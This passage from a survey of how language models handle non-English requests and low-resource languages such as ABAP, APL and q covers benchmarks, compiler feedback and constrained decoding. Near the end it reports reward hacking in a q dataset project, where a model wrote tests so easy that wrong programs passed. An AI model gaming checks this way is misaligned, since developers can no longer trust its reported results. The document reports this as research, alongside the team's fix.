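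Fine-tuning and test feedback can also be combined. *Retriv at BLP-2025 Task 2* (2025) describes a system that fine-tunes an open model and then has it revise its code after failed tests. Islam, Ataullha and Azad (2025), in *PyBangla at BLP-2025 Task 2*, ran an open multilingual model without fine-tuning in a loop of writing, testing and correcting code.

The competition scores and TigerCoder's gains come from different comparisons, so they don't show which approach is better. Both of the scores near 84% come from combining translation with tests, so neither measures what translation alone contributes. They do show that a strong general model can handle most short Bangla requests with this kind of help. A dedicated model makes more sense when a developer needs a small one, for example to run on their own hardware.

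### Comments and names in the code

Code written inside companies often contains the local language. In 2015 Pawelka and Juergens found much more German in the comments and identifiers of industrial projects than in open-source ones. A coding model has to understand this text and sometimes add to it.

Katzy, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering*, tested this on 2,500 source files from GitHub, 500 each with comments in English, Dutch, Polish, Greek and Chinese. They removed one comment from each file and had CodeGemma, CodeLlama, CodeQwen1.5, GraniteCode and StarCoder2 fill it in. These are small base models, with 7 or 8 billion weights, and are several generations old. The researchers gave them the first three tokens of the original comment, because otherwise the models wrote almost everything in English. Native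 speakers then judged the 12,500 results, marking a comment correct only if it contained all the information in the original, and partly correct if it had a small error such as a wrong variable name.

CodeGemma had the highest score in English. Its results were as follows.

| Language | Correct | Partly correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 81.2% | 15.2% | 3.6% |
| Dutch | 59.6% | 19.6% | 20.8% |
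| Polish | 54.2% | 29.2% | 16.6% |
| Greek | 51.8% | 23.4% | 24.8% |
| Chinese | 11.0% | 44.2% | 44.8% |

Four of the five models wrote the fewest correct comments in Chinese. The exception was CodeQwen1.5, whose developers trained it on Chinese as well as English. Even so, it got only 16.8% of the Chinese comments right, slightly more than its 15.6% in Greek.

The team sorted the mistakes into 26 types in four groups: errors of meaning, errors of language, faults typical of language models (such as repetition or failing to stop), and wrong comment syntax. Greek had 979 language errors, compared with 66 in English. The Chinese comments were fluent, with only 17 language errors and none in grammar, but they were often wrong or too vague. They had 2,915 errors of meaning, compared with 786 in English. The models invented facts four times as often in Chinese as in English, and left out important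 details in 413 Chinese comments, compared with 19 English ones.

The fall from 81% to 11% probably overstates the effect of language alone. The files were different in each language, so the Chinese comments may have been harder to reconstruct, and different native speakers judged each set. Still, strict marking can't easily explain the number of invented facts.

Katzy and colleagues also checked whether software could replace the human judges. Older metrics such as BLEU count the words that a comment shares with the original. Newer ones such as BERTScore use a language model to compare their meanings. Neither kind reliably separated correct comments from incorrect ones, and the newer metrics often scored random tokens as high as real comments. They also made the gap between languages look smaller than it was. When the team used BERTScore to label comments as correct or incorrect, 1.4% of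 the English comments labelled correct had a major error, compared with 23.3% of the Greek ones.

Language models did better as judges, though not in every language. The eight tested included Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Their agreement with human judges was scored on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement by chance. The best scored between 0.6 and 0.8, but none reached 0.3 in Chinese. They were also poor at spotting language errors. With one style of prompt, a large Qwen model returned empty forms for more than 80% of the Dutch comments. A company that ranks models by automatic scores could therefore choose the wrong one for its non-English code. The choice matters because replacing CodeQwen1.5 with CodeGemma would have raised the share of correct comments by 27.6 points in English but lowered it in Chinese.

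### Coding agents with non-English instructions

A coding agent spends most of its time reading code and error messages, so the language of the request should matter less. *MAPS* (Hofman, Brokman and colleagues, 2025) translated 100 tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports from open-source Python projects, into 11 languages, left the code in English, and asked an agent running on GPT-4.1 to fix the bugs. *Terminal-Bench-LILT* (Kim, Uhlig and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent's average success rate outside English was only 1.3% lower in relative terms. Across all its tests, which also covered mathematics and web research, *MAPS* found larger losses where more of the input was in the other language.

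*Chinese Language Is Not More Efficient Than English in Vibe Coding* (Ren, Shen and colleagues, April 2026) found a wider gap. Agents were given 50 bug reports from the same source, in English and in a professional Chinese translation. MiniMax-2.7 fixed 66.0% in English and 61.5% in Chinese, GLM-5 fixed 64.6% and 55.1%, and GPT-5.4-mini fixed 36.0% and 26.1%. These percentages leave out runs that didn't produce a usable patch. MiniMax had 11 such runs in Chinese and none in English, and counting them as failures would lower its Chinese score to 48%. All three models did worse in Chinese, but with so few bug reports, differences of 5 to 10 points could be due to chance.

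Ren and colleagues tested a popular claim that Chinese prompts save up to 40% of the cost because Chinese text is compact, and their results don't support it. Chinese used 28% more tokens than English with MiniMax, 9% more with GPT-5.4-mini and 2% fewer with GLM-5. A fair comparison also has to include failed attempts, so they divide the cost of an attempt by the success rate. GPT-5.4-mini succeeds 36.0% of the time in English and 26.1% in Chinese. With token counts as the cost, it therefore needs 1.09 × 36.0 / 26.1, or about 1.5 times as many tokens for each bug it fixes in Chinese. Even GLM-5 needs about 15% more tokens per fix. The token counts may be partly estimates, because for each model the prompt and output tokens differ between the languages by almost exactly the same ratio.

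Translated bug reports still describe software made for English speakers. For Terminal-Bench-LILT, Kim and colleagues instead had native-speaking programmers write 300 tasks from scratch in ten languages, based on problems that arise in their own countries. GPT-5.5, the best of six models from the first half of 2026, passed 63.1% of its trials. Scores were lowest in Hindi and German, at about 50 to 53% for each of the top three models, so the amount of text in a language is a poor guide to performance on these tasks. The scores don't measure how much worse agents do than in English, because the team chose writers for their ability to design tasks that challenge models.

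Every task also came with an English translation of the instructions, so the team could change the language of the request and keep everything else the same. They did this for three languages and three models. The pass rate never changed by more than 7 points, and in six of the nine comparisons it changed by less than 5.

The agents mostly lacked local knowledge that the tasks required but the instructions didn't include. In one task, the agent has to fit Japanese log messages into a terminal 40 columns wide. Some Japanese characters take up more columns than a Latin letter, and some invisible ones take up none, so a program that only counts characters gets the width wrong. A Japanese programmer would know this, but the instructions don't explain it in either language. In another task, the agent must break lines of Czech text by the rules of Czech typography. The instructions give some of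 these rules, such as never leaving a one-letter preposition at the end of a line, but the agent has to know the rest. Translating such a request into English doesn't supply the missing rules. The user can add them, but only if they know which ones the agent is likely to miss.

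## ABAP, SAP's proprietary business language

In most of the experiments with Japanese, Bangla or Czech, the requests were for Python, which the models handle well. With ABAP, the main difficulty is the programming language. SAP's software handles accounting, purchasing, stock and other business processes, and companies write ABAP programs to adapt it to their own rules. The language is over 40 years old and not obscure. *Benchmarking Specialist Programming Languages* (2026), by Cosine, a firm that sells coding models, reports that more than 400,000 organisations use SAP's systems.

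Very little ABAP code is public. A program that calculates one company's discounts is of little use to anyone else and may reveal how the business works, so it stays inside the company's SAP system. ABAP also runs only in SAP's own environment, which gives students and hobbyists little reason to write it. Wallraven and colleagues quote Peter Färbinger, who wrote in 2024 that the world had far too little ABAP code to train a model like ChatGPT. SAP has since trained a model on more than 300 million lines of its own ABAP code, so the shortage is of public code.

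ABAP differs from the popular languages in ways that affect the errors described below. Statements end with a full stop instead of a semicolon or a line break. Database queries are part of the language, and programs usually hold lists of data in internal tables. The programmer must declare the type of data each table contains, and the syntax check rejects a program that uses the wrong type.

SAP also has a stricter variant, ABAP Cloud, in which programs may use only the parts of SAP's software that SAP has approved. This follows SAP's "clean core" principle, under which, as Techzine explains, companies should extend the software without altering its core, because alterations make later updates difficult. ABAP Cloud is in effect a dialect of ABAP, so interference can occur when a model that has learned from older ABAP writes code that was correct for decades but that ABAP Cloud rejects. Many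 companies need to convert older ABAP code now because SAP's maintenance for its older business system ends in 2027.

### Compiler feedback over five rounds

In August and September 2025, Wallraven and colleagues at the Cologne University of Applied Sciences ran the main test from outside SAP of how well language models write ABAP. One of the team works for CONSILIO, a consultancy for SAP customers. CONSILIO's *Does AI speak ABAP?* (2026) calls their test the first publicly available scientific study of ABAP code generation. There was some earlier research, but much of it relied on a few test cases or on checking by hand.

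For each of the 180 tasks (HumanEval plus the 16 database tasks), the team asked a model for a complete class, a unit of code that here contained one public method. A script created the class on an SAP system, ran the syntax check and, if the code passed, ran the unit tests. If either step failed, the script sent the model the error message and asked for a corrected version, up to five times. The team repeated this procedure ten times for every task, so each figure in the table is the share of 1,800 runs that had succeeded by a given round of feedback.

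| Model | First answer | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.3% | 41.8% | 58.7% | 68.6% | 74.2% | 77.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.1% | 41.5% | 52.8% | 63.2% | 69.8% | 74.7% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 1.4% | 13.6% | 26.3% | 35.3% | 41.8% | 46.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.1% | 12.9% | 20.1% | 24.4% | 26.8% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 11.7% | 16.2% | 17.9% | 19.3% | 20.2% | 20.9% |
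| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.7% | 12.2% | 16.9% | 20.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 6.0% | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.7% | 12.4% | 13.0% |

In one passage, Wallraven and colleagues say GPT-5 scored 52.8% after two rounds, but their full results list that score for Claude Sonnet 4 and 58.7% for GPT-5. An eighth model, Codestral 22B, scored zero throughout because it kept mixing explanations into its answers and the script could not extract the program. Its score is therefore weak evidence of how well it can write ABAP.

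A model's first answers were a poor guide to its final results. Qwen3-Coder, which was trained specifically for programming, did far better than GPT-OSS 120B at first but far worse by the end. It had apparently learned more ABAP in training but was poor at using error messages to fix its code. For a programmer who can run the code, a model's ability to correct mistakes matters more than the quality of its first answer.

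The two best models were still improving when the experiment stopped. GPT-5 repaired 28% of its failed programs in the first round of feedback and 29% of the remaining ones in the second, but only 11% in the fifth. Claude's repair rate fell more slowly, from 23% to 16%. In the last round Claude gained 4.8 points and GPT-5 gained 2.9, so Claude might have caught up to GPT-5 if the experiment had run a few more rounds.

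### Errors before and after the syntax check

Claude and GPT-5 both failed mostly at the syntax check, which accounted for 82% of Claude's failures, but they tended to make different mistakes there. Of GPT-5's syntax errors, 43% concerned declarations, such as using a variable without declaring it, and 41% were invalid characters or unexpected symbols. Of Claude's syntax errors, 55% involved data types, such as an assignment between mismatched types.

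The high share of syntax failures makes wrong logic look rarer than it was. The script ran the unit tests only on programs that had passed the syntax check, so a program with both a syntax error and a logical error counted only as a syntax failure. By a rough estimate from the published percentages, GPT-5 produced about 4,700 failed programs over all rounds, of which about 720 failed at the unit tests. About 1,390 other programs passed everything. So about two-thirds of GPT-5's programs that compiled were correct. The same calculation gives about 60% for Claude. Repeated failures on the same task pull both figures down, but syntax errors were clearly only part of the problem.

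The database tasks, which are closest to what ABAP programmers do at work, were somewhat harder than average for the best models. After five rounds, GPT-5 had solved 68.1% of them and Claude 66.3%. GPT-OSS 120B solved 58.1% of them, compared with 46.2% of the whole benchmark. These differences don't mean much, because there are only 16 database tasks and one task changes a score by about 6 points.

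The experiment has two larger limitations. The feedback came from the same unit tests that decided the score, which probably inflated the final results, though most of the messages reported syntax errors that any ABAP programmer would also see. The experiment also didn't include the same tasks in Python with the same prompts and script, so it's unclear exactly how much of the failure rate was due to ABAP and how much to other conditions, such as the instruction to return code without explanation.

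### Twenty tasks that no model solved

After five rounds, GPT-5 and Claude had success rates either above 90% or no higher than 10% on most tasks, with few tasks in between. A programmer whose task has failed after five rounds would therefore gain little by starting again with the same model.

All eight models failed 20 of the tasks on every attempt. Wallraven and colleagues suggest that feedback helps a model fix its syntax but can't supply the logical understanding that a task requires. That may be true of some tasks, but it seems unlikely to explain these 20. One is to find the largest number in a list (task 35 in HumanEval's numbering), and another is to join a list of strings into one (task 28). GPT-5 certainly understands how to do both, and much smaller models solve over 90% of HumanEval in Python.

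A more likely cause is a mismatch between the programs and the tests. Nineteen of the 20 tasks involve lists, and an ABAP method has to declare the type of table it accepts. The team wrote the tests in advance, so a correct program could fail because it declared a different type from the one the test used. Some of the adapted tests may also contain errors, as the first translations of MGSM did. If the tests are at fault, GPT-5's final score is too low. It succeeded in 77.1% of all runs and in about 87% of the runs on the other 160 tasks.

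### SAP's model and constrained decoding

SAP has tried to prevent errors while the model is writing a program, rather than leave the compiler to report them afterwards. *SAP Boosts ABAP Code Generation with Constrained Decoding and NVIDIA NIM* (Ben Othman, Sohrabi-Jahromi and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that SAP trained on its 300 million lines of internal code, along with documentation and hand-labelled examples. At ten tokens a line, that is about 3 billion tokens of code, far less than the 64 billion per language that Yang and colleagues used to compare popular languages, but probably much more ABAP than any other developer could collect.

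They call this SAP's own foundation model, but it may not have been trained from scratch. In a 2026 description of its tools, SAP wrote that its code completion runs on StarCoder 2, an open coding model from 2024, fine-tuned on SAP's internal ABAP code. Starting from an existing model would make sense, since it can already program and mainly has to learn ABAP.

SAP then added constrained decoding. At step i, the model has already written the tokens x₁ to xᵢ₋₁, and it gives every possible next token t a probability, P_model(t | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁). A parser, which is a program that analyses code according to the grammar of a language, checks whether each candidate could come next. Ben Othman and colleagues write this check as a function G, which is True if the code so far, followed by t, conforms to ABAP syntax. The valid tokens form the set

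Vᵢ = { t | G(x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, t) = True }

and the software chooses the most probable token in that set:

xᵢ = argmax P_model(t | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), for t in Vᵢ

Suppose a program should subtract a discount from a price, and the model has written `net = price - discount`. The probabilities below are invented for the example.

| Next token | Probability | Valid in ABAP? |
|---|---|---|
| `;` | 0.6 | No |
| `.` | 0.3 | Yes |
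| `*` | 0.1 | Yes |

Without the parser, the software would choose the semicolon, which ends a statement in Java and many other languages, and the program would fail the syntax check. The parser removes the semicolon, so the software chooses the full stop. The multiplication sign stays in the set because the model could still complete `net = price - discount *`, for example with a number. The parser must accept any unfinished code that could still become valid, or the model could never write anything longer than one token. If the software picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, instead of always taking the most probable, it rescales the remaining tokens' probabilities to add up to 1. Here the full stop would get 0.75 and the multiplication sign 0.25.

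The parser also has to keep track of open blocks because in ABAP, as in most languages, a program can't close a class while one of its methods is still open. SAP's version checks whole statements as well as single tokens, and it can switch between the rules of standard ABAP and those of ABAP Cloud from one request to the next. Because the parser has to run at every step, SAP wrote it in Rust, a fast language, and built it into the software that runs the model. Ben Othman and colleagues report that the checks add very little time.

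In a test on ABAP Cloud programming tasks, where the generated code had to pass all of a task's unit tests, GPT-4 passed just over half, SAP's model passed 76%, and the same model with constrained decoding passed 84%. Most of the improvement over GPT-4 came with the specialised model. Constrained decoding then cut failures by a third, from 24% of tasks to 16%. GPT-4 was released in 2023 and was a weak baseline by May 2025, so the result doesn't show that SAP's model was better than the best general models of the time.

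### What a grammar check can't find

Some of the remaining failures were probably logic errors, which a grammar check can't catch. If the model in the example had written `net = price + discount.`, the program would add the discount to the price instead of subtracting it, but the statement would still be valid ABAP. The parser only checks whether symbols appear in an allowed order and has no information about what the user wanted.

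A grammar check alone also misses many errors that a compiler would find. The statement `net = price - discount.` is grammatical even if the program never declares `discount` or declares it with a type that can't be subtracted. To detect this, the checker has to look up declarations and compare types. That goes beyond the examples Ben Othman and colleagues give, such as unbalanced blocks and calls that ABAP Cloud forbids. In the Cologne experiment, errors in declarations and data types together made up about half of GPT-5's syntax errors and more than two-thirds of Claude's.

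Constrained decoding prevents an error, so the model doesn't need another round to repair it. But it requires access to the model's token probabilities during generation, which SAP has with its own model, so a customer who uses GPT-5 or Claude through an ordinary interface can't add an ABAP parser. Compiler feedback works with any model that can understand the error messages.

The 84% scored by SAP's model and GPT-5's 77.1% are not directly comparable, because they come from different tests. GPT-4 passed just over half of SAP's tasks, while the much stronger GPT-5 solved only 19.3% of the Cologne tasks with its first answer. GPT-5 is very unlikely to be worse at ABAP than GPT-4, so the difference must come mainly from the tasks and the test conditions. SAP based its tasks on real work in ABAP Cloud, whereas most of the Cologne tasks are Python exercises converted to ABAP. A fair comparison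 would require running SAP's model on the Cologne tasks or GPT-5 on SAP's.

### Joule for Developers and SAP-ABAP-1

SAP sells its AI functions for programmers as Joule for Developers. Rother (2025) announced the ABAP version at the start of 2025, with code completion, explanations of existing code, and automatic unit tests. It worked only with SAP's cloud products, and customers with a private cloud system needed the 2025 release. These requirements excluded many of the companies with the most old code to maintain.

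Researchers outside SAP have had trouble testing Joule. *Evaluating SAP Joule for Code Generation* (2025) tested Joule only on JavaScript, because the version in the SAP programming tool they used did not yet officially support ABAP generation. Joule also had no interface for automatic requests, so the researchers had to enter each one by hand. This made it impractical to collect enough answers for pass@k or to use a standard benchmark.

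Software-Heroes' *Changes in Joule 4 Developers* (2026), an article on a website for ABAP programmers, reports that the first version of Joule disappointed many people because AI development had moved in another direction before SAP released it. Users could call up Joule only at fixed points in the programming tool, such as a menu entry for explaining a class, and a company had to update its SAP system to get new functions. Coding agents, by contrast, can choose which files to read and which tools to use.

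SAP also offers a model called SAP-ABAP-1, which other software can use through SAP's AI platform. SAP describes it as a foundation model trained on millions of lines of ABAP, and advertises superior accuracy without giving a benchmark score. The first release concentrates on explaining code, and SAP still described the model that way in July 2026. Explanations are useful to a company replacing a 20-year-old program whose author has left, but they don't show how well the model writes ABAP.

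### Agents connected to an SAP system

During 2026, SAP opened its systems to other companies' models. In an interview SAP published in August, Sonja Liénard, its head of ABAP platform, said that programmers could now write ABAP in the editor Visual Studio Code with GitHub Copilot or Amazon Q as the assistant. SAP had also released an ABAP server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard through which agents use external tools, so any agent that supports MCP can work with ABAP code and SAP systems. *SAP Teched 2026* (Björn S., 2026) reports that presenters at SAP's developer conference in October used the server with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

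Connecting an agent to a system that can check its code matters more for ABAP than for Python, because an agent can run Python on almost any computer but needs an SAP system to find out whether an ABAP program is valid. Wallraven and colleagues had to write their own script to create classes, run the checks and return the messages. An agent connected to an SAP system can do all this itself and can also look up how the company's existing programs do things. Agents that can run their code have made large gains in q, another proprietary language.

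SAP is building agents too. It released the first in June 2026 to help companies move their old programs to SAP's current software. By November, according to Software-Heroes' *DSAG Future Day and WG Meeting* (2026), SAP was concentrating on three agents: one for this migration, one for making code follow the clean-core rules, and one for modernisation. Liénard also said that SAP was making its ABAP AI functions available for private cloud systems from the 2021 release onwards and replacing the monthly fee per user with charges for actual use.

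She named two risks that compiler feedback does little to reduce. AI can write plausible code with subtle errors, and a migration can lose some of the old program's business logic. For instance, an old program may contain an undocumented exception for one supplier. A new version without it would compile and pass unit tests written by a model that had overlooked the exception. SAP's answer is to have agents do the testing while people review the critical steps. The reviewers still have to know, or find out, what the old program was supposed to do.

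### Scores for models from 2026

Cosine has published some of the few ABAP scores for newer models. In March 2026 it tested GPT-5.4 and two open models, Kimi K2.5 and Devstral, on about 200 tasks in ABAP, COBOL, Rust and the chip-design language Verilog. The tasks included completing code, fixing bugs and adding features. Pass rates in ABAP and Verilog were around 20 to 30%, and Kimi K2.5 outperformed GPT-5.4 in ABAP.

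By May, Cosine had extended the benchmark to 13 languages and used it to test Lumen Outpost, a model it had made by training Kimi K2.6 further. Cosine's *Lumen Outpost Benchmark Report* (2026) gives these pass@3 scores for the two models.

| Language | Kimi K2.6 | Lumen Outpost |
|---|---|---|
| ABAP | 20.0% | 31.3% |
| Rust | 37.5% | 55.6% |
| Fortran | 52.2% | 63.2% |
| Java | 63.6% | 76.5% |
| COBOL | 70.8% | 68.8% |

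Lumen Outpost's gain in ABAP suggests that further training on a neglected language still helps a strong 2026 model. But the benchmark has only 750 test slots, about 58 per language on average, so an 11-point difference could represent only six or seven slots. Cosine also designed and ran the benchmark, and it sells the model that came first.

The gap between ABAP and Java is much larger, at more than 40 points for both models, although the tasks were different in each language and the ABAP ones may have been harder. COBOL is also an old business language whose code is mostly kept inside companies, yet both models scored about as well in it as in Java. Either Cosine's COBOL tasks were easier than its ABAP ones, or the models have had more COBOL than ABAP to learn from.

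Cosine set long tasks modelled on real development work, while most of the Cologne tasks require only a single short function, so these results don't mean that models got worse at ABAP after GPT-5 reached 77.1% in Cologne. There are no public ABAP scores for the leading models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2, or for agents that use SAP's new server. GPT-5's result is more than a year old, so a company that wants to know what a current agent can do in ABAP will have to test one on its own system.

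## APL and q, two array languages

ABAP works much like other languages that models know well, but APL and q require a different way of thinking, and they too have little public code. Both are array languages, in which one operation usually applies to a whole list or table at once. Kenneth Iverson devised APL around 1960 as a mathematical notation, and programmers write it with special symbols such as `⍳` and `⍴`. The British company Dyalog sells a widely used version. q is the language of kdb+, a database that banks and trading firms use to analyse market data. Arthur Whitney created kdb+ at Kx Systems (now KX) in the late 1990s, and q is a more readable layer on top of K, his terser earlier language. Most q code belongs to financial firms that don't publish it.

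### Why Python habits fail

Python follows the school rule that multiplication comes before addition, so `2*3+4` is 10. In APL and q, each operation takes everything to its right as one of its inputs, so the same expression in q is 2 times 7, or 14.

In APL, `⍳` followed by a number produces the whole numbers from 1 to that number. APL evaluates `10-3-⍳4` from right to left, as follows.

| Part | Result |
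|---|---|
| `⍳4` | 1 2 3 4 |
| `3-⍳4` | 2 1 0 −1 |
| `10-3-⍳4` | 8 9 10 11 |

Someone with Python habits would subtract 3 from 10 first, then subtract each of 1, 2, 3 and 4 from 7, and expect 6 5 4 3. Someone who also counted from 0, as Python does, would expect 7 6 5 4. To get 6 5 4 3, a model has to write `(10-3)-⍳4`. Without the brackets, the expression is still valid APL, so it gives the wrong numbers and no error message.

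The meaning of a symbol also depends on its inputs. This happens occasionally in Python, where a minus sign subtracts in `10-3` and negates in `-3`, but in APL nearly every symbol has two meanings. `⍳4` makes a list, while `'APL'⍳'L'` finds the position of L in the word, which is 3. q uses the few symbols on an ordinary keyboard, so each needs several meanings. `5?10` draws five random numbers below 10, but `10 20 30?20` returns 1, the position of 20 in the list when counting from 0. To interpret a symbol correctly, a model has to track what kind of data is on each side of it.

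Array programmers also avoid many of the loops that Python programmers write. To make a 3-by-3 table with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, a Python programmer might fill in the cells one at a time. An APL programmer can write `3 3⍴1,3⍴0`. The `3⍴0` makes three zeros, `1,` puts a 1 in front of them, and `3 3⍴` copies 1 0 0 0 into the table row by row, repeating the pattern until the table is full. The 1s land on the diagonal because the pattern is one number longer than a row.

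In *How Coding Agents and Frontier Models Reshaped What's Possible in q* (2026), an article for KX, Rich blames the poor results of 2025 on these features as well as the shortage of code. He says that a small misunderstanding can completely change what a q program does, and that models often wrote code that looked plausible but was subtly wrong. The syntax check caught most of the failed programs in ABAP, but more mistakes get past a syntax check in an array language, so a model that can run its code also has to check that the results are right.

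A smaller problem is that APL's symbols can each take several tokens. GPT-4's tokeniser builds tokens from bytes, and a symbol like `⍳` is three bytes long, so it can take up to three tokens. Alderson, in *Which programming languages are most token efficient*, had Claude Code run a public copy of this tokeniser on programs from Rosetta Code, a website that collects solutions to the same tasks in many languages. The tokeniser split `⍳`, `⍴` and `⌽` into several tokens each. The APL programs averaged 110 tokens, about the same as Clojure, the most compact of the 19 popular languages he had compared. J, an array language that uses keyboard characters, averaged 70.

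Alderson presents this as an informal comparison, and he ran APL on fewer tasks than the popular languages. The result suggests that APL's symbols cancel out much of the saving from its short programs. But the symbols can't be the main reason that models did badly in array languages, because models also did badly in q, which uses keyboard characters.

### Dyalog's reports on APL, 2024 to 2026

Dyalog's staff have described their experience with language models in several talks and articles. None contains a benchmark, but they show how experienced APL programmers' opinions changed.

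In the 2024 talk *Experimenting with Large Language Models for APL*, Park asked GPT-3.5 for a function to fetch a cat fact from a website. The model's code called `⎕CURL`, which doesn't exist in Dyalog APL, and its explanation wrongly called `⍸` the key operator, which is `⌸`. Claude 3.5 Sonnet used HttpCommand, a real Dyalog tool, but gave it inputs in the wrong form, so the program stopped with a length error. A corrected version worked. GPT-3.5 was already old by then, so some of the difference between the two models reflects progress made before the talk.

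The following April, Becker and Wolfson (2025) still gave a discouraging assessment in *Dyalog and AI*. In their slides, they called generating Python, JavaScript and web pages a "piece of cake" but added "APL, not so much (yet)". They hoped that more published APL, retrieval and better models would help, and pointed out that models handle mathematics fairly well although its notation is arguably less consistent than APL's.

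Dyalog's *DYNA Fall 2025 – A Review* summarises a talk that Stefan Kruger of Dyalog gave in New York in September 2025. He said the leading models could correctly explain even quite complex APL but struggled to write it unaided. He demonstrated an agent that ran code and tests and read the documentation. It did better, but the productivity gain was still far below what a Python developer could expect.

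Dyalog's view had changed by 2026. *Working with LLMs and Dyalog* says models were "abysmal" at APL before November 2025, because they got the order of execution wrong and struggled with arrays and syntax. It dates the improvement to the release of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 around that time. It says the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google write "passable" APL that is still naive and Python-like, but they can do non-trivial work.

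The change was probably less sudden than this suggests. According to the 2026 article, models improved most at explaining APL, but Kruger had already called their explanations good two months before the date the article gives for the change. Coding agents also came into wide use around the same time, so better tools may account for part of the improvement.

The article's main advice is to let the model run APL. Dyalog includes a command-line program, dyalogscript, that runs a file of APL code. The author told Claude Code where to find it and asked it to work out how to use it, which took a few minutes. Claude found, for instance, that dyalogscript reports success to the operating system even when the APL code has failed, so an agent has to read the output to detect errors. The author put the basic instructions in a skill file so that Claude wouldn't have to work them out again in every session.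 A second skill file lets the agent search Dyalog's documentation, for example to look up how a built-in function handles its inputs.

As a test, Claude then had to explain `3 (⍴⍴1,0⍴⍨⊢+.*∘⍳-∘≢) 4`. The expression extends the diagonal trick to any number of dimensions. Here it makes a 4 by 4 by 4 cube with 1s along the diagonal from one corner to the opposite one. Claude ran parts of the expression separately and found the key step, which computes 4 + 16 = 20 zeros to put after the 1. Repeating this 21-number pattern to fill the 64 cells puts 1s at positions 0, 21, 42 and 63, the four cells on that diagonal. The explanation is correct and took about two and a half minutes. ChatGPT, which couldn't run APL, gave a confident answer that made no sense. The two products use different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of running the code.

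dyalogscript starts afresh each time, which makes it a poor fit for a large APL application whose data and functions stay in memory while people work on it. Dyalog is developing tools that connect an agent to a running session. Slides from Dyalog's September 2025 talk list what agents need: code stored as text files, a way to run it from the command line, and detailed error messages. Python offers all of these by default, while APL programmers have traditionally saved their code in workspaces, which are not text files.

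Dyalog's account is a practitioner's judgement based on a few examples, and the company would benefit if programmers believed that AI works well with APL. But Dyalog had been frank about the poor results of 2024 and 2025, which makes its later praise more believable, and it still puts APL far behind the mainstream languages. It expects little help from the AI developers, because they have no real incentive to improve their models' APL. That may be true of APL, but OpenAI's *Advancing coding in low‑resource programming languages* (2026) describes work on COBOL, Fortran, OCaml and Visual Basic. Some of these languages run banking and other essential services, which gives AI developers a commercial reason to support them that APL may not offer.

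### Morgan Stanley's q models

While Dyalog gave existing models better tools, a team from the bank Morgan Stanley and the AI company Prime Intellect trained models to write q, and published the models, data and code in August 2025. The team started from Qwen 2.5, an open model family, in five sizes from 1.5 to 32 billion weights (Hogan, Brown and colleagues, 2025, *Technical Report: Full-Stack Fine-Tuning for the Q Programming Language*).

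q had no established benchmark, so they had to build one. They took programming puzzles from LeetCode that came with a Python solution and tests. Qwen 2.5 32B translated each solution into q, with up to eight attempts, and translated the tests in a separate step. To help it, the software added the most similar puzzle already solved to the prompt. Each q program then had to produce the same results as the Python one, with GPT-4.1 mini deciding whether results in different formats were equivalent. After every 20 new solutions, the team fine-tuned the model on everything solved so far and let it try the remaining puzzles again. Progress stopped after about 50 rounds. A manual check removed the errors that the software had missed, leaving 678 problems, of which 542 were for training and 136 for testing.

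In an earlier version of this process, the model wrote each solution and its tests together, and the number of solved puzzles rose quickly. The team then inspected the results and found that the model was writing tests so easy that wrong programs could pass. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its score by exploiting a weakness in the scoring. For example, in one puzzle the program must compute a researcher's h-index, the largest number h such that h of their papers have at least h citations each. One of the puzzle's five tests uses a researcher with four papers and no citations, so the answer is 0. A program that always returned 0 would pass this test and fail the other four, but a model that wrote its own tests could write only easy ones like this.

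Reward hacking, usually associated with reinforcement learning, happened here during data collection because the software kept whatever passed and the model then trained on it. Hogan and colleagues fixed the problem by separating the two jobs and requiring each program to pass several of the original LeetCode tests. Far fewer programs passed, but the data were much better.

Before training, they gave existing models one attempt at each of the 136 test problems. The models had to write q from a description, translate Python solutions into q, and translate q solutions into Python.

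| Model | Description to q | Python to q | q to Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 27.2% | 30.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.5% | 16.2% | 88.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.9% | 3.7% | 86.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 6.6% | 0.7% | 84.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.0% | 0.7% | 75.0% |

All five models could read q far better than they could write it, as Kruger had found with APL. Giving the models a correct Python solution, so that they didn't have to solve the puzzle themselves, helped Opus 4 slightly and made Sonnet 4 and the larger Qwen worse. So most of the difficulty was in writing q.

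Error messages and documentation helped the stronger models a lot. With four attempts at each problem, Sonnet 4 solved 31.6% of them. It solved 41.9% when it also received feedback after each failure, and 68.4% when it was given a short guide to q and some example programs as well. Under the same three conditions, Opus 4 solved 39.7%, 54.4% and 66.9%. GPT-4.1 stayed at around 3% in all three, so a model apparently needs some ability in the language before it can use this kind of help.

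The first stage of training was continued pretraining on raw q code and documentation. The team collected freely licensed q code from GitHub and the official documentation from KX's website. They had Qwen rate each file's usefulness from 0 to 10 and kept those that scored at least 4. After a manual check, only about 1.6 million tokens remained. The two largest models soon began to memorise this material instead of learning from it, so the team stopped training them early.

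The gain from this stage was small. The 7-billion-weight model had solved no problems from a description before training. In trial runs, continued pretraining raised that to between four and nine of the 136. Larger models benefited more. Continued pretraining also helped with building the dataset, a process that had stalled before this stage and solved many more puzzles after it.

Supervised fine-tuning brought a much larger improvement. The team made eight examples from each of the 542 training problems, for writing q, translating in both directions and translating tests. In another set of trial runs, the 7-billion-weight model solved 46.3% of the test problems with fine-tuning alone, but 37.5% when continued pretraining came first. Hogan and colleagues suggest that general knowledge of q conflicts somewhat with the Python-like style of the puzzles. They kept continued pretraining because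 they wanted the models to be useful for other q work too.

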